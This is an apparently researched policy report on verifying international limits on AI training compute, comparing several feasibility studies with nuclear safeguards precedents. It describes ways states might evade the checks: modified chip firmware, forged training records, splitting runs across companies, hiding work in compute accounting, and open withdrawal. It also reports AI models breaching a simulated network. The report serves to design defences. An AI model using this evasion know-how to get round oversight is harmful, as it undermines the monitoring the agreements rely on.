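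The guarantee also requires that no chips be exempt. Shavit concedes that some will have to be, at least until inspectors can reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, and would also like to spare education and small-scale research the burden of compliance. With exemptions, the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. Exempting 1 percent of 20 million chips would leave 200,000 unmonitored, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 145 days at 40 percent of full speed.

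Even if all of this works, the guarantee covers only training runs of at least twice the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Extending it to runs that barely reach the threshold would double the number of inspections to about 306,000.

Uncertainty about these conditions lowers the overall chance of detection. A scheme might have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation if all the conditions hold, and no chance otherwise. If a government thought there was an 80 percent chance that they all held, the overall chance of detection would be 72 percent. Increasing the sample to raise the 90 percent to 99 percent would raise the overall chance only to 79 percent.

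### The nuclear precedent

Shavit treats the 90 percent detection probability that the Verifier wants as an input and doesn't derive it from the harm a missed run would cause. Nuclear inspectors have a more developed method, which starts from the amount of material a bomb requires. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

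The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, the estimate is seven to ten days. Material in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency uses these estimates to decide how soon it has to detect a diversion, and therefore how often to inspect.

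A target for detection probability therefore includes an amount and a deadline. The glossary's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. The agency sets such targets separately for each state after analyzing how that state could technically acquire weapons material, and it keeps the resulting plans in internal documents. Individual checks can have fairly low detection rates. In one example, inspectors count fresh fuel items and verify them with a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects. That rate applies to a single activity, so it is weak evidence of the agency's overall target.

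AI verification could borrow this structure, but the numbers would have a weaker basis. The threshold H corresponds to the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. There is also no agreed amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, which is why the proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

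Detecting a run in time to stop it is also harder. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site the size of Colossus 2 would take less than five hours. A Verifier that detects the run up to 30 days after it ends will usually be too late to stop the model from being finished. Shavit suggests that a Verifier who wants to interrupt illegal runs could set H to a fraction of the real limit and sample chips continuously. Setting H to a tenth of the limit would require ten times as many inspections.

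The IAEA's history also shows why a high detection probability at known sites isn't enough. The agency used to concentrate on declared material at declared facilities. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities at undeclared locations, it began checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

### Detecting a violation in time to respond

American arms control policy has traditionally used a more flexible standard, requiring that the United States be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, cites a 1989 US government assessment of START that reflects this approach. The assessment distinguished between gathering information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

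This standard tolerates small violations. When both sides had thousands of nuclear warheads, a few hidden missiles would have barely changed the balance, so the Verifier could accept a substantial chance of missing them. It only had to be confident of detecting a violation large enough to matter, before the other side could benefit from it.

Gan's model offers a way to estimate the equivalent deadline for AI. In the model, two countries agree to pause when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the beginning of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months. This is longer than its original lag because much of its earlier progress came from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

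The time available to detect a secret program shrinks as the pause continues. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months, so a program that starts later can move faster. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. Detecting a program ten months after it began would be soon enough if it started when the agreement did, but too late if it started a year later.

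More evenly matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. If the two countries had equal capabilities, either one would take the lead as soon as it cheated. The deadline for detection would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows. Gan's figures are illustrative and rest on an assumed scenario, but they suggest that a fixed standard such as "detection within a year" could become inadequate while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

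Shavit's 30-day rounds would fit within any of the deadlines Gan calculates. However, the probability of detection builds gradually during a long run. If the illegal part of a run lasts a year, a 90 percent chance of detection by the end means a chance of only a little over 40 percent after three months. A detection target therefore needs a deadline based on when the violation starts to matter, which may be well before the training run ends.

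### How much detection is enough to deter cheating?

If the aim is to discourage violations, a much lower detection probability may be enough. Suppose that a state would gain G from an undetected violation, compared with complying, and lose L if the Verifier caught it. With a detection probability of d, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − d) × G − d × L

Cheating stops being worthwhile on average once d reaches G ÷ (G + L). The table shows this threshold for several values of G and L, and the number of inspections that Shavit's formula would require for 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 million chips.

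| Gain from success compared with loss if caught | Detection probability needed to deter | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 6,300 |
| About half (Gan's example) | 32% | 25,400 |
| Equal | 50% | 46,000 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 153,000 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 306,000 |

By this calculation, a 90 percent target would deter a state that valued success up to nine times as much as it feared getting caught. Gan's example requires a much lower detection probability. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without the other responding, and 1.0 if the two end up racing. A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to cancel the advantage.

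The payoffs are invented. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on national survival and strategic control, so the 32 percent figure only illustrates the method and shouldn't serve as a target for a real agreement. The calculation also assumes that governments choose based on average outcomes. A leader who is willing to gamble or who underestimates the inspectors might cheat anyway.

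Deterrence also requires a credible penalty. In Gan's model, the only penalty is that the other country resumes development, which puts both back in a race. This threat is credible if the other country would rather race than fall behind, as it would with the payoffs above. But Gan also models a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then keep waiting even after it discovered that the follower had cheated, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

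Governments could add other penalties, such as sanctions, but the feasibility studies contain little about them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should follow detection, and Harack and colleagues place most forms of enforcement outside the scope of their work. This makes it difficult to say whether any particular detection probability would be high enough to deter, since that also depends on L.

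Monitoring that deters cheating in theory may not reassure the country relying on it. At the 32 percent detection probability in Gan's example, a state that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. Given the costs Gan assumes, neither country would pay for this. At the start of the pause, the most they would be willing to spend would give a detection probability of about 49 percent.

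That cost is another invented input. Under Shavit's formula, six times as many inspections at 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 150 inspectors instead of 25, so money might not be a serious obstacle. The loss of secrecy, which Gan's model leaves out, may be a bigger problem. More inspections also create more opportunities for false alarms.

### Why one missed run might matter more

Unlike a diverted batch of plutonium, which can produce only a limited number of weapons, a trained model is a file that can be copied repeatedly. Shavit notes that someone who has trained a model illegally can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. Inspectors who discover the training run a month later may be able to prove that it happened, but they have no reliable way to recover every copy.

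Cheating on an AI agreement could also have a larger strategic effect than cheating on a nuclear one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expected a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly might have no comparable reason for restraint. G could then be so much larger than L that even a 99 percent chance of detection would be too low to deter cheating. A government that feared a rival's monopoly would also worry more about the remaining 1 percent chance of missing a violation than it would about a few extra missiles.

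A single missed run might be less serious. Shavit points out that a model's error falls slowly as training compute increases, so a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may have limited consequences. A cheater could also overtake a paused rival and still lose the race. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the point where the leader stopped. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after the pause ends, because its research is much faster.

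These arguments apply to different kinds of violation. The 90 percent target may be more than adequate for a run slightly above a low cap, if the resulting model is no better than those that other countries already have. For a run that could give one country a decisive advantage, the same target would mean accepting a one-in-ten chance of an outcome that the agreement is meant to prevent. A government could reasonably require a higher probability of detection for larger runs, which the formula suggests is easy to achieve in theory. With 153,000 inspections a year, inspectors would expect to make 23 finds for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the chance of missing it through bad luck is negligible. The remaining risk is that one of the formula's conditions has failed.

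### Leaving the number to governments

The choice of a target has been political before. Daley describes how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in early 1963 over inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides considered on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical finding, given that inspections could also serve as cover for spying. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

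Harack and colleagues similarly write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that governments negotiating AI agreements will have to weigh certainty against time, cost and security risks. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, achieved rather high certainty, but it took years to negotiate and focused narrowly on one kind of activity. Harack and colleagues expect that states could adjust the intensity of hardware-based checks quite finely until both sides were satisfied.

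To show why there is no general answer, they imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. They write that whether the other 20 percent is acceptable depends on the political reasons for the agreement. The answer is clearer for a training cap. If the system covered 80 percent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 4 million could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week at 40 percent of full speed. That might be tolerable in an agreement meant to build confidence, but it would defeat even the highest of the proposed caps unless something else prevented the state from using those chips together.

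Leaving the target open is reasonable in a study that covers many kinds of agreement, but it means the study's "Yes" for verifying data-center rules after five years of work isn't tied to any detection probability. A government that insisted on 99 percent might reach a different verdict from one that accepted 50 percent. The choice of tools could also limit what governments can ask for. Harack and colleagues warn that oversight of personnel doesn't scale the way hardware-based oversight does, so agreements that depend on it might achieve much less certainty. But personnel measures such as interviews and whistleblower programs are among the few that could start soon.

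## How hostile is the other side assumed to be?

Shavit's sampling formula gives the same answer for a careless company as for a government with its own hackers, as long as the firmware works and the register of chips is complete. Whether those conditions hold depends on how hard the Prover tries to break them, so each study has to make assumptions about the Prover's motives and resources.

### What the Prover would do in secret

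The covert adversary in Shavit's scheme cheats only if it can still appear compliant, so it avoids risks that are likely to expose it. The definition puts no limit on its skill, and Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that attack the hardware, the software and the supply chain.

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine evasion by the most advanced states, which have physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on getting around the checks. They want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, so that a 100-day run would last over 27 years. They accept that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

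They also warn against assuming that governments will train AI only in the ways companies do. Companies choose a training method because it saves money, but a government with something to hide might accept a more expensive one.

A stronger opponent leaves the Verifier with fewer usable tools. Scher and Thiergart judge that existing AI chips are probably too insecure to report their own location reliably if a top-tier state attacks them. The same chips might be secure enough against a smuggler.

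### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues give reasons for each of their four pessimistic assumptions.

Scher and Thiergart have three reasons for assuming that training spread across many sites loses little efficiency. A plan that works under this assumption will also work if the assumption is wrong, Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart's calculations make the assumption hard to rule out. They also assume that algorithms may improve rapidly. There is ample evidence that this has happened before, and a scheme designed without allowing for such progress could fail if the progress continued.

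The other two assumptions are that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even this work in detail. Harack and colleagues expect AI to become important to the most sensitive parts of government. They want to confront what they call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that proves a state's compliance may also help its enemies. They reason that a method acceptable to an intelligence agency would usually protect commercial secrets too.

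The assumptions about distributed training and algorithms describe technology that makes cheating easier for any violator, however hostile it is. The assumptions about secret work are more relevant to hostility because they describe states that fear each other, but even a government that never cheats may have military secrets to protect.

None of the four specifies how much effort a state would put into cheating. For that, Harack and colleagues, like Shavit, assume a covert adversary, one that wants to appear compliant. Their pessimism therefore makes their conclusions more robust to better algorithms and official secrecy, but not to a Prover that stops caring how it appears.

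### Cheating in secret, cooperating in public

Most of the studies assume that a state will be very hostile in what it does in secret and, separately, that it will be very cooperative in what it allows foreigners to do openly.

| Study | What the Prover might do in secret | What it still does openly |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Attack chips, software and the supply chain | Runs the logging firmware, keeps training records, hands over chips for inspection |
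| Scher and Thiergart | Spend billions on evasion | Reports its chips, admits inspectors, accepts cameras |
| Baker and colleagues | Submit false declarations, hide chips | Declares its large clusters and their use, accepts monitoring devices |
| Harack and colleagues | Evade any check if it expects to succeed | Opens data centers, installs verification hardware, sends data to a neutral site |

Harack and colleagues call this combination paradoxical, but it can be rational. A government may value its rival's restraint enough to admit inspectors and still hope to gain more by deceiving them. If it expelled the inspectors, it would probably lose the rival's restraint.

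Spending "billions on evasion" sounds more like a worst case than it is. A state that spent nothing on evasion but refused every inspector and device would defeat more of the proposed methods than one that spent billions but let them in. Scher and Thiergart avoid this problem by assuming strong political will among the major powers, which they compare to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but on a global scale. Their conclusion that verification is likely feasible rests on that assumption and doesn't cover how likely governments are to reach that level of commitment.

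### Which checks need consent

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by the permission each one requires, and list ways around them.

| Class | Whose agreement it needs | Methods | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody's | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Disguised power use, shell companies, a small and secretive staff, older or locally made chips |
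| Access-dependent | The suspected state's | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Concealed hardware or code, altered logs, work at an unregistered organization |
| Hardware-dependent | That of the countries and companies that make chips | Location tracking, automatic reporting by chips | Modified chips or firmware, false locations |

The boundaries between these classes are less firm than they appear in the table. Wasil and colleagues put whistleblowers in the first class, but they note that a determined state might stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad. They propose regular in-person interviews, which require access. Inspectors who visit a data center probably can't detect an unauthorized training run unless its chips keep activity logs. Even satellites work better with cooperation, since a treaty can commit each side not to interfere with the other's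 observations.

Most methods in the later studies need the Prover's consent. Of the six layers Baker and colleagues describe, national intelligence is the only one a Verifier could operate entirely alone. The Verifier needs permission to install network taps and power sensors, and can interview staff only if they are available.

If a state withdrew its consent, the Verifier could still watch large known sites from above, track equipment purchases and collect intelligence. Harack and colleagues explain that this would not be enough to verify rules on what data centers compute. Satellite images show the rough scale of a site, but not which of many possible kinds of work its hardware is doing. Spies and hackers might learn more, but their access can disappear when the target changes its security practices. A government may also be unable to use what it learns, because publishing the evidence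 could expose its source.

The Cold War offers some support for a more optimistic view. Harack and colleagues say that until the INF Treaty of 1987, agreements to control nuclear weapons relied only on unilateral verification, which doesn't need the other side's consent. But satellites that can count missile silos can't distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work in the same building. Unilateral methods could help reveal an undeclared site or a suspicious purchase, but they couldn't establish that a known data center was obeying a training cap.

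### Leaving the agreement openly

Shavit's model assumes a covert adversary, which by definition excludes open withdrawal. Scher and Thiergart do not cover withdrawal conditions or enforcement. Yet a state that has legally built large data centers, perhaps to run existing models, could expel the inspectors and start training.

Detection would be immediate, but there might be little time to respond. A site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would reach the highest proposed cap in 19 days, while one with 100,000 would need more than nine months. Scher and Thiergart favor concentrating chips in fewer places because this makes them easier to monitor, but a state that left the agreement would then already have its chips concentrated.

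Harack and colleagues discuss withdrawal more directly than the others. They write that every scheme must allow for a host state seizing equipment on its territory by force. They suggest that states could keep some of their chips in neutral countries so that they would have more to lose by leaving, and could increase this share gradually and in step with each other.

A large share of the chips would have to be abroad to slow the run much. If the owner of the 1.5 million chips had moved half of them abroad, the run would take 39 days instead of 19. Extending it to about six months would require moving 90 percent. Few governments would welcome that much dependence on a foreign host, particularly for chips that their armed forces use.

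Another option is to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a license. If the Verifier issued the licenses, a state that left the treaty might lose the use of its chips, but its rival could also switch off its data centers while the treaty was still in force. Harack and colleagues compare this to the mutual vulnerability behind nuclear deterrence, which suggests it isn't unthinkable, though they acknowledge it makes the politics harder. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the Prover issues its own licenses and the Verifier can see but not refuse them. This would help expose secret use, but it wouldn't stop a state that had decided to leave.

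### Companies that pool their chips

Governments can also cheat through companies. Suppose a state orders ten firms with 500 H100s each to contribute to one secret run. Their chips would together perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, or 17 times the draft treaty's cap.

The government in this example would be the single entity controlling the chips, so Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale activity covers the violation. It would be hard to detect, however, because each firm on its own could fall below the declaration threshold. Shavit proposes sampling all owners' chips as one pool, which addresses the splitting of chips among firms as long as small owners are registered.

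Harack and colleagues propose random tests of small workloads. If a violator split a run into 1,000 pieces and the Verifier tested 1 percent of all workloads, the chance of testing at least one piece would be above 99.99 percent. However, the test also has to reveal that the piece belongs to a larger run. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that Verifiers would need to tell whether training in different data centers at different times was for the same model. A violator with a convincing cover story for each piece could therefore avoid detection even if some pieces were tested.

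Once the Verifier finds such a run, it has to work out who is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory. They would normally notice a violation before a foreign Verifier did, so a failure to report it could suggest complicity. This rule works well against a negligent government, but at the first signs of an investigation, a guilty one could report a company that had acted on its orders, so that the company would be punished and the government cleared.

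Collusion is also a problem for indirect verification, in which a national regulator checks companies and an international body checks the regulator. Harack and colleagues expect Provers to prefer this arrangement because it protects their secrets. But the arrangement offers little assurance if the government that runs the regulator ordered the violation.

### When one side makes the chips

Some proposals rely on AI chips to record their own activity or refuse forbidden work. But chipmakers are based in particular countries, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. If a chipmaker helped its government cheat, its chips could falsely report compliance. If the Verifier's government controlled the chipmaker, an honest Prover might fear spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the severe problems for on-chip verification, especially between the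 United States and China.

According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to examine all of a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Taking one chip apart therefore doesn't prove that the next is safe.

Destroying a random sample of chips may expose a violator who has to modify thousands of them. But if a single modified chip among 10,000 is enough to compromise a cluster, destroying 100 chips gives only a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 50 percent chance would require destroying half the cluster. At $30,000 per chip, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, destroying even 100 chips would cost $3 million.

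The two governments could jointly supervise chip design and manufacture, but this would expose some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the companies and their home states unless someone invents a way to protect those secrets.

### Devices that both sides can trust

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because they can be much simpler than AI chips, but they also create new suspicions. The Prover may worry that a foreign network tap is copying its models, while the Verifier may worry that the Prover has altered the tap to hide a violation.

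Mutual vetting is meant to reassure both the Prover and the Verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides use the same simple, published design for the devices and perhaps develop it together. The Prover could watch the devices being made, scan them, take a random sample apart and physically restrict what they can transmit. The Verifier could rely on a supply chain it trusts, seal the devices in enclosures that would reveal tampering and regularly inspect a sample of them. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent for such collaboration when they worked together on nuclear verification.

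Vetting is most convincing for a basic power meter. A device that monitors traffic between AI chips has to process enormous amounts of data, and the fastest chips for this job are the hardest to examine. Harack and colleagues do not settle whether existing high-performance networking equipment could be trustworthy enough, or whether simpler equipment would slow the data center too much. They suggest that each side might install its own device and compare the results. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not which device was at fault.

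Even if the devices are trustworthy, analyzing what they collect is still a problem, because checking a training run may require access to the model, code and data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this analysis in a neutral data center, preferably in a third country, that both sides inspect and monitor. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The center would test the Prover's data and release only a verdict on compliance. If someone attacked the building, either side could erase the center's memory or destroy its equipment.

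In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The Prover controls the surrounding room and limits the information that leaves, so it doesn't have to trust the Verifier's chips completely. This seems to address the problem of a partisan chipmaker better than a center that requires both sides to trust the same hardware. But the Prover still has to bring its most valuable secrets into a room full of its rival's computers, and a single leak could be irreversible.

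Both designs require security that may not yet exist. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is believed to be robust against serious attacks by a capable cyber power, and that reaching that level of security will take years of intense work. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues describe whether anyone can build a neutral data center as "a major crux" for AI verification, and their more optimistic conclusion about regulating data centers after a few years of effort depends heavily on the answer.

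### Does refusal show guilt?

A Prover that distrusts these devices might refuse them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could then presume that the Prover is violating the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without a rule like this, any violator could escape detection by refusing inspection.

Even an honest state may refuse inspections. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal information about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. They also note that a state could abuse the right to demand short-notice inspections by asking to see places unrelated to the agreement.

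Suppose that 10 percent of states are cheating and that 80 percent of cheaters would refuse a particular inspection. If only 2 percent of honest states would refuse it, there is an 82 percent chance that a state that refuses is cheating. If 20 percent of honest states would refuse, the chance falls to 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that refusal is strong evidence of cheating only when an honest state has little to fear from accepting. Presuming that a state is guilty because it refuses is therefore justified only if the devices are trustworthy, so the presumption can't substitute for trustworthy devices.

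Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could define refusal itself as a violation of procedure, so that other states would not have to infer hidden training. Those states could then respond in stages, by asking for clarification, demanding closer inspection or calling for a temporary shutdown of the site. This is fairer to an honest state with secrets, but it gives a dishonest state time to finish a training run during the dispute.

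### What better AI hackers change

These assumptions about attackers all date from 2023 to 2025, when breaking into a well-defended network took scarce human skill. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The tests were run with safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra starting access.

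This doesn't overturn the assumption of a top-tier state attacker, since Shavit already assumed one, as did Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart even listed the new threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification. But more attackers might now come close to that level. Harack and colleagues suggested that on-chip mechanisms could at least be too difficult for attackers with few resources to circumvent. That assumption is now less safe, because a company or a smaller state may be able to buy skills that it could not have hired people to provide.

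More capable attackers are especially worrying for equipment that is hard to repair. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already made. A chip that resists every known attack when an agreement begins would have to keep resisting attacks as AI systems improve. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

AI that is good at breaking into computer networks could also help the Verifier. Its engineers could use AI to search a device for flaws before installing it, and its intelligence agencies could use it to look for hidden projects without anyone's consent. But a state that expects more intrusions will probably be more reluctant to connect foreign equipment to its data centers. This skill is also weak evidence that AI can help someone open a sealed enclosure unnoticed or forge a training record. Devices with no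 outside connection and inspectors who count chips in person are less exposed to network attacks, but the Prover has to agree to let them in.

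## Which of the tools exist today, and which are still to be built?

Governments couldn't yet carry out many of the checks in the studies, even if they agreed to all of them. Other fields have long used inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower programs. The technical tools mostly combine parts that companies already sell, such as power meters, with parts that exist only as designs.

One reason some of these tools are still to be built is that few people have worked on them. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list had received little or no work. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, described an early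 workshop of about 40 people where consensus on what to build was still emerging. Interest has grown since 2025. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed several of these tools.

### Checks built into the chip

On-chip checks begin with secure boot, which stops a chip from running system software unless an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has digitally signed it. A digital signature is a number calculated from the file and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key should be able to produce it.

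Baker and colleagues propose approved software that keeps a log of the chip's work. For each job, the chip would issue a signed certificate showing which code and data produced which model. A Prover might delete the certificate for a forbidden job, so the chip would also need to count the certificates it issues, using a counter that nobody can reset. If the counter stood at 500 and the Prover handed over 499 certificates, the Verifier would know one was missing.

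The software also has to recognize what the chip is doing. A developer could disguise a model's weights as ordinary data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem. A Prover could also connect a cluster of compliant chips to modified ones that log nothing, so each chip would have to check the others.

Some of the technology is already in commercial use. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited, open-source version of the certificates. But as of July 2025, a complete log that a hostile state couldn't evade was still a proposal, and Baker and colleagues thought the security features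 of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough.

The snapshots of model weights in Shavit's scheme are further from being ready. Harack and colleagues gave the scheme little space because it relies on "speculative" chip features that are not yet available. Wasil and colleagues considered a different feature, firmware that automatically reports forbidden uses of a chip. The closest precedent they found is a line of Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 whose firmware and drivers detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia designed that feature to deal with miners, who have far fewer resources than a government.

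Harack and colleagues expect that, even with a finished design, chips with a new mechanism would need several years to become a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines, so the Verifier can compare the traffic with the work the Prover declared. Companies already use taps to monitor ordinary business networks, but AI clusters move far more data.

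The most informative place for a tap is between chips, where data moves at terabytes per second. Baker and colleagues explain that these connections are often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Connections between servers are easier to tap because they carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards, but they reveal less about what each chip is doing. At either speed, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to take samples or process the data immediately.

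Harack and colleagues propose that the devices give the Verifier only cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. The Prover keeps the data, and the Verifier can later demand to see the data for a few of the commitments. If the method is sound, the Prover can't substitute different data that gives the same commitment.

The traffic data includes low-level instructions for the chips, and the Verifier must work out from these instructions whether the cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem".

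Confidential Computing creates another difficulty because it can encrypt the traffic between chips so that network taps can't read it. The Prover would have to share the keys with monitored equipment or turn the feature off during normal work. Baker and colleagues treat on-chip checks and network taps as largely independent layers, but here the checks can interfere with the taps. They suggest using Confidential Computing only for occasional tests on a small fraction of the chips.

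In July 2025, taps suited to this job were still only a proposal. The choice of tool remains unsettled. In 2026, Cankaya called a recent draft of a tap-based system outdated, partly because less invasive ways to collect the evidence seemed promising.

### Power sensors and compute accounting

A few standard electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data center. Measuring each chip separately is harder and may require a redesigned server with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Putting a sensor on each of the world's 20 million AI chips would require at least ten times as many sensors as the number of H100s Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. One sensor for each eight-chip server would reduce the total to 2.5 million, but the measurements would be less precise.

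The Verifier then has to turn the readings into an estimate of how much computing took place and check that the declared work explains nearly all of it. This is compute accounting. It is difficult because a chip may run at anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the job. Baker and colleagues describe three methods:

- Count the hours that the chips were active, and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken if the Prover ran it efficiently.
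- Estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, and compare it with the number that the declared work required.
- Compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

The first method depends heavily on what counts as efficient. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, and the Prover declares jobs that add up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, these jobs would take all 300,000 chip-days. If the Prover has secretly reached 50 percent, they take only 240,000, which leaves enough for a hidden run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's cap.

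The Verifier could assume 50 percent efficiency to be safe, but an honest Prover running at 40 percent could not then explain a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. They acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology, which could be politically awkward between rivals.

The second method has a different weakness. Training software often repeats calculations because that is faster than storing the results. The repeats use electricity but don't add to the work the Prover declares. If the Verifier allows for too many repeats, the Prover can hide other work among them. Banning repeats would solve this but make training considerably less efficient.

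The third method needs a reliable prediction of each job's power pattern. A Prover might also finish a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that would be. The meters exist, but as of July 2025 no method of compute accounting was precise enough for a treaty.

### Re-execution

To re-execute part of a training run, the Verifier chooses two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), repeats the declared training from the earlier one and checks whether this produces the later one. Success shows that the record is consistent, but the Verifier also needs to know that the Prover couldn't have produced such a record without doing the training.

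A Prover could forge a training record in several ways. It could join records from two different runs, leaving a single false step where they meet. If the record had 1,000 segments and the Verifier re-executed ten at random, it would have only a 1 percent chance of choosing the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little compute on every segment. A Prover could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of learning them.

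Researchers have developed some defenses against forgery. One requires the training to start from random weights and process the data in a random order, neither of which the Prover can choose. Another tests whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the data it was just trained on, as a real one should. But a random order doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The known defenses are also heuristics, so they don't rule out a forgery that nobody has thought of.

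Re-execution is the most developed technical method for checking declared training. Researchers published prototypes in 2021 and 2023, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged code and data among the main open problems.

### A data center that both sides trust

The Verifier needs somewhere to re-execute this work without exposing the Prover's secrets. Researchers have suggested two kinds of site, a neutral data center and smaller trusted clusters, but both were only proposals in July 2025. Harack and colleagues listed "a roadmap" toward a neutral data center as a research priority, so the field still lacked a realistic plan for building one.

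Zero-knowledge proofs let a Prover show mathematically that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya wrote in 2026 that these proofs looked more viable in the near term than expected and could remove much of the need for a sealed facility. This is one designer's judgment about a draft design. Producing a proof also takes much more computing than the original computation.

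### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors already check nuclear, chemical and missile facilities. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the expertise to inspect data centers existed, but that inspectors would need to know what standards to apply. Writing such standards can take a long time. The verification protocol for the original START treaty ran to 500 pages.

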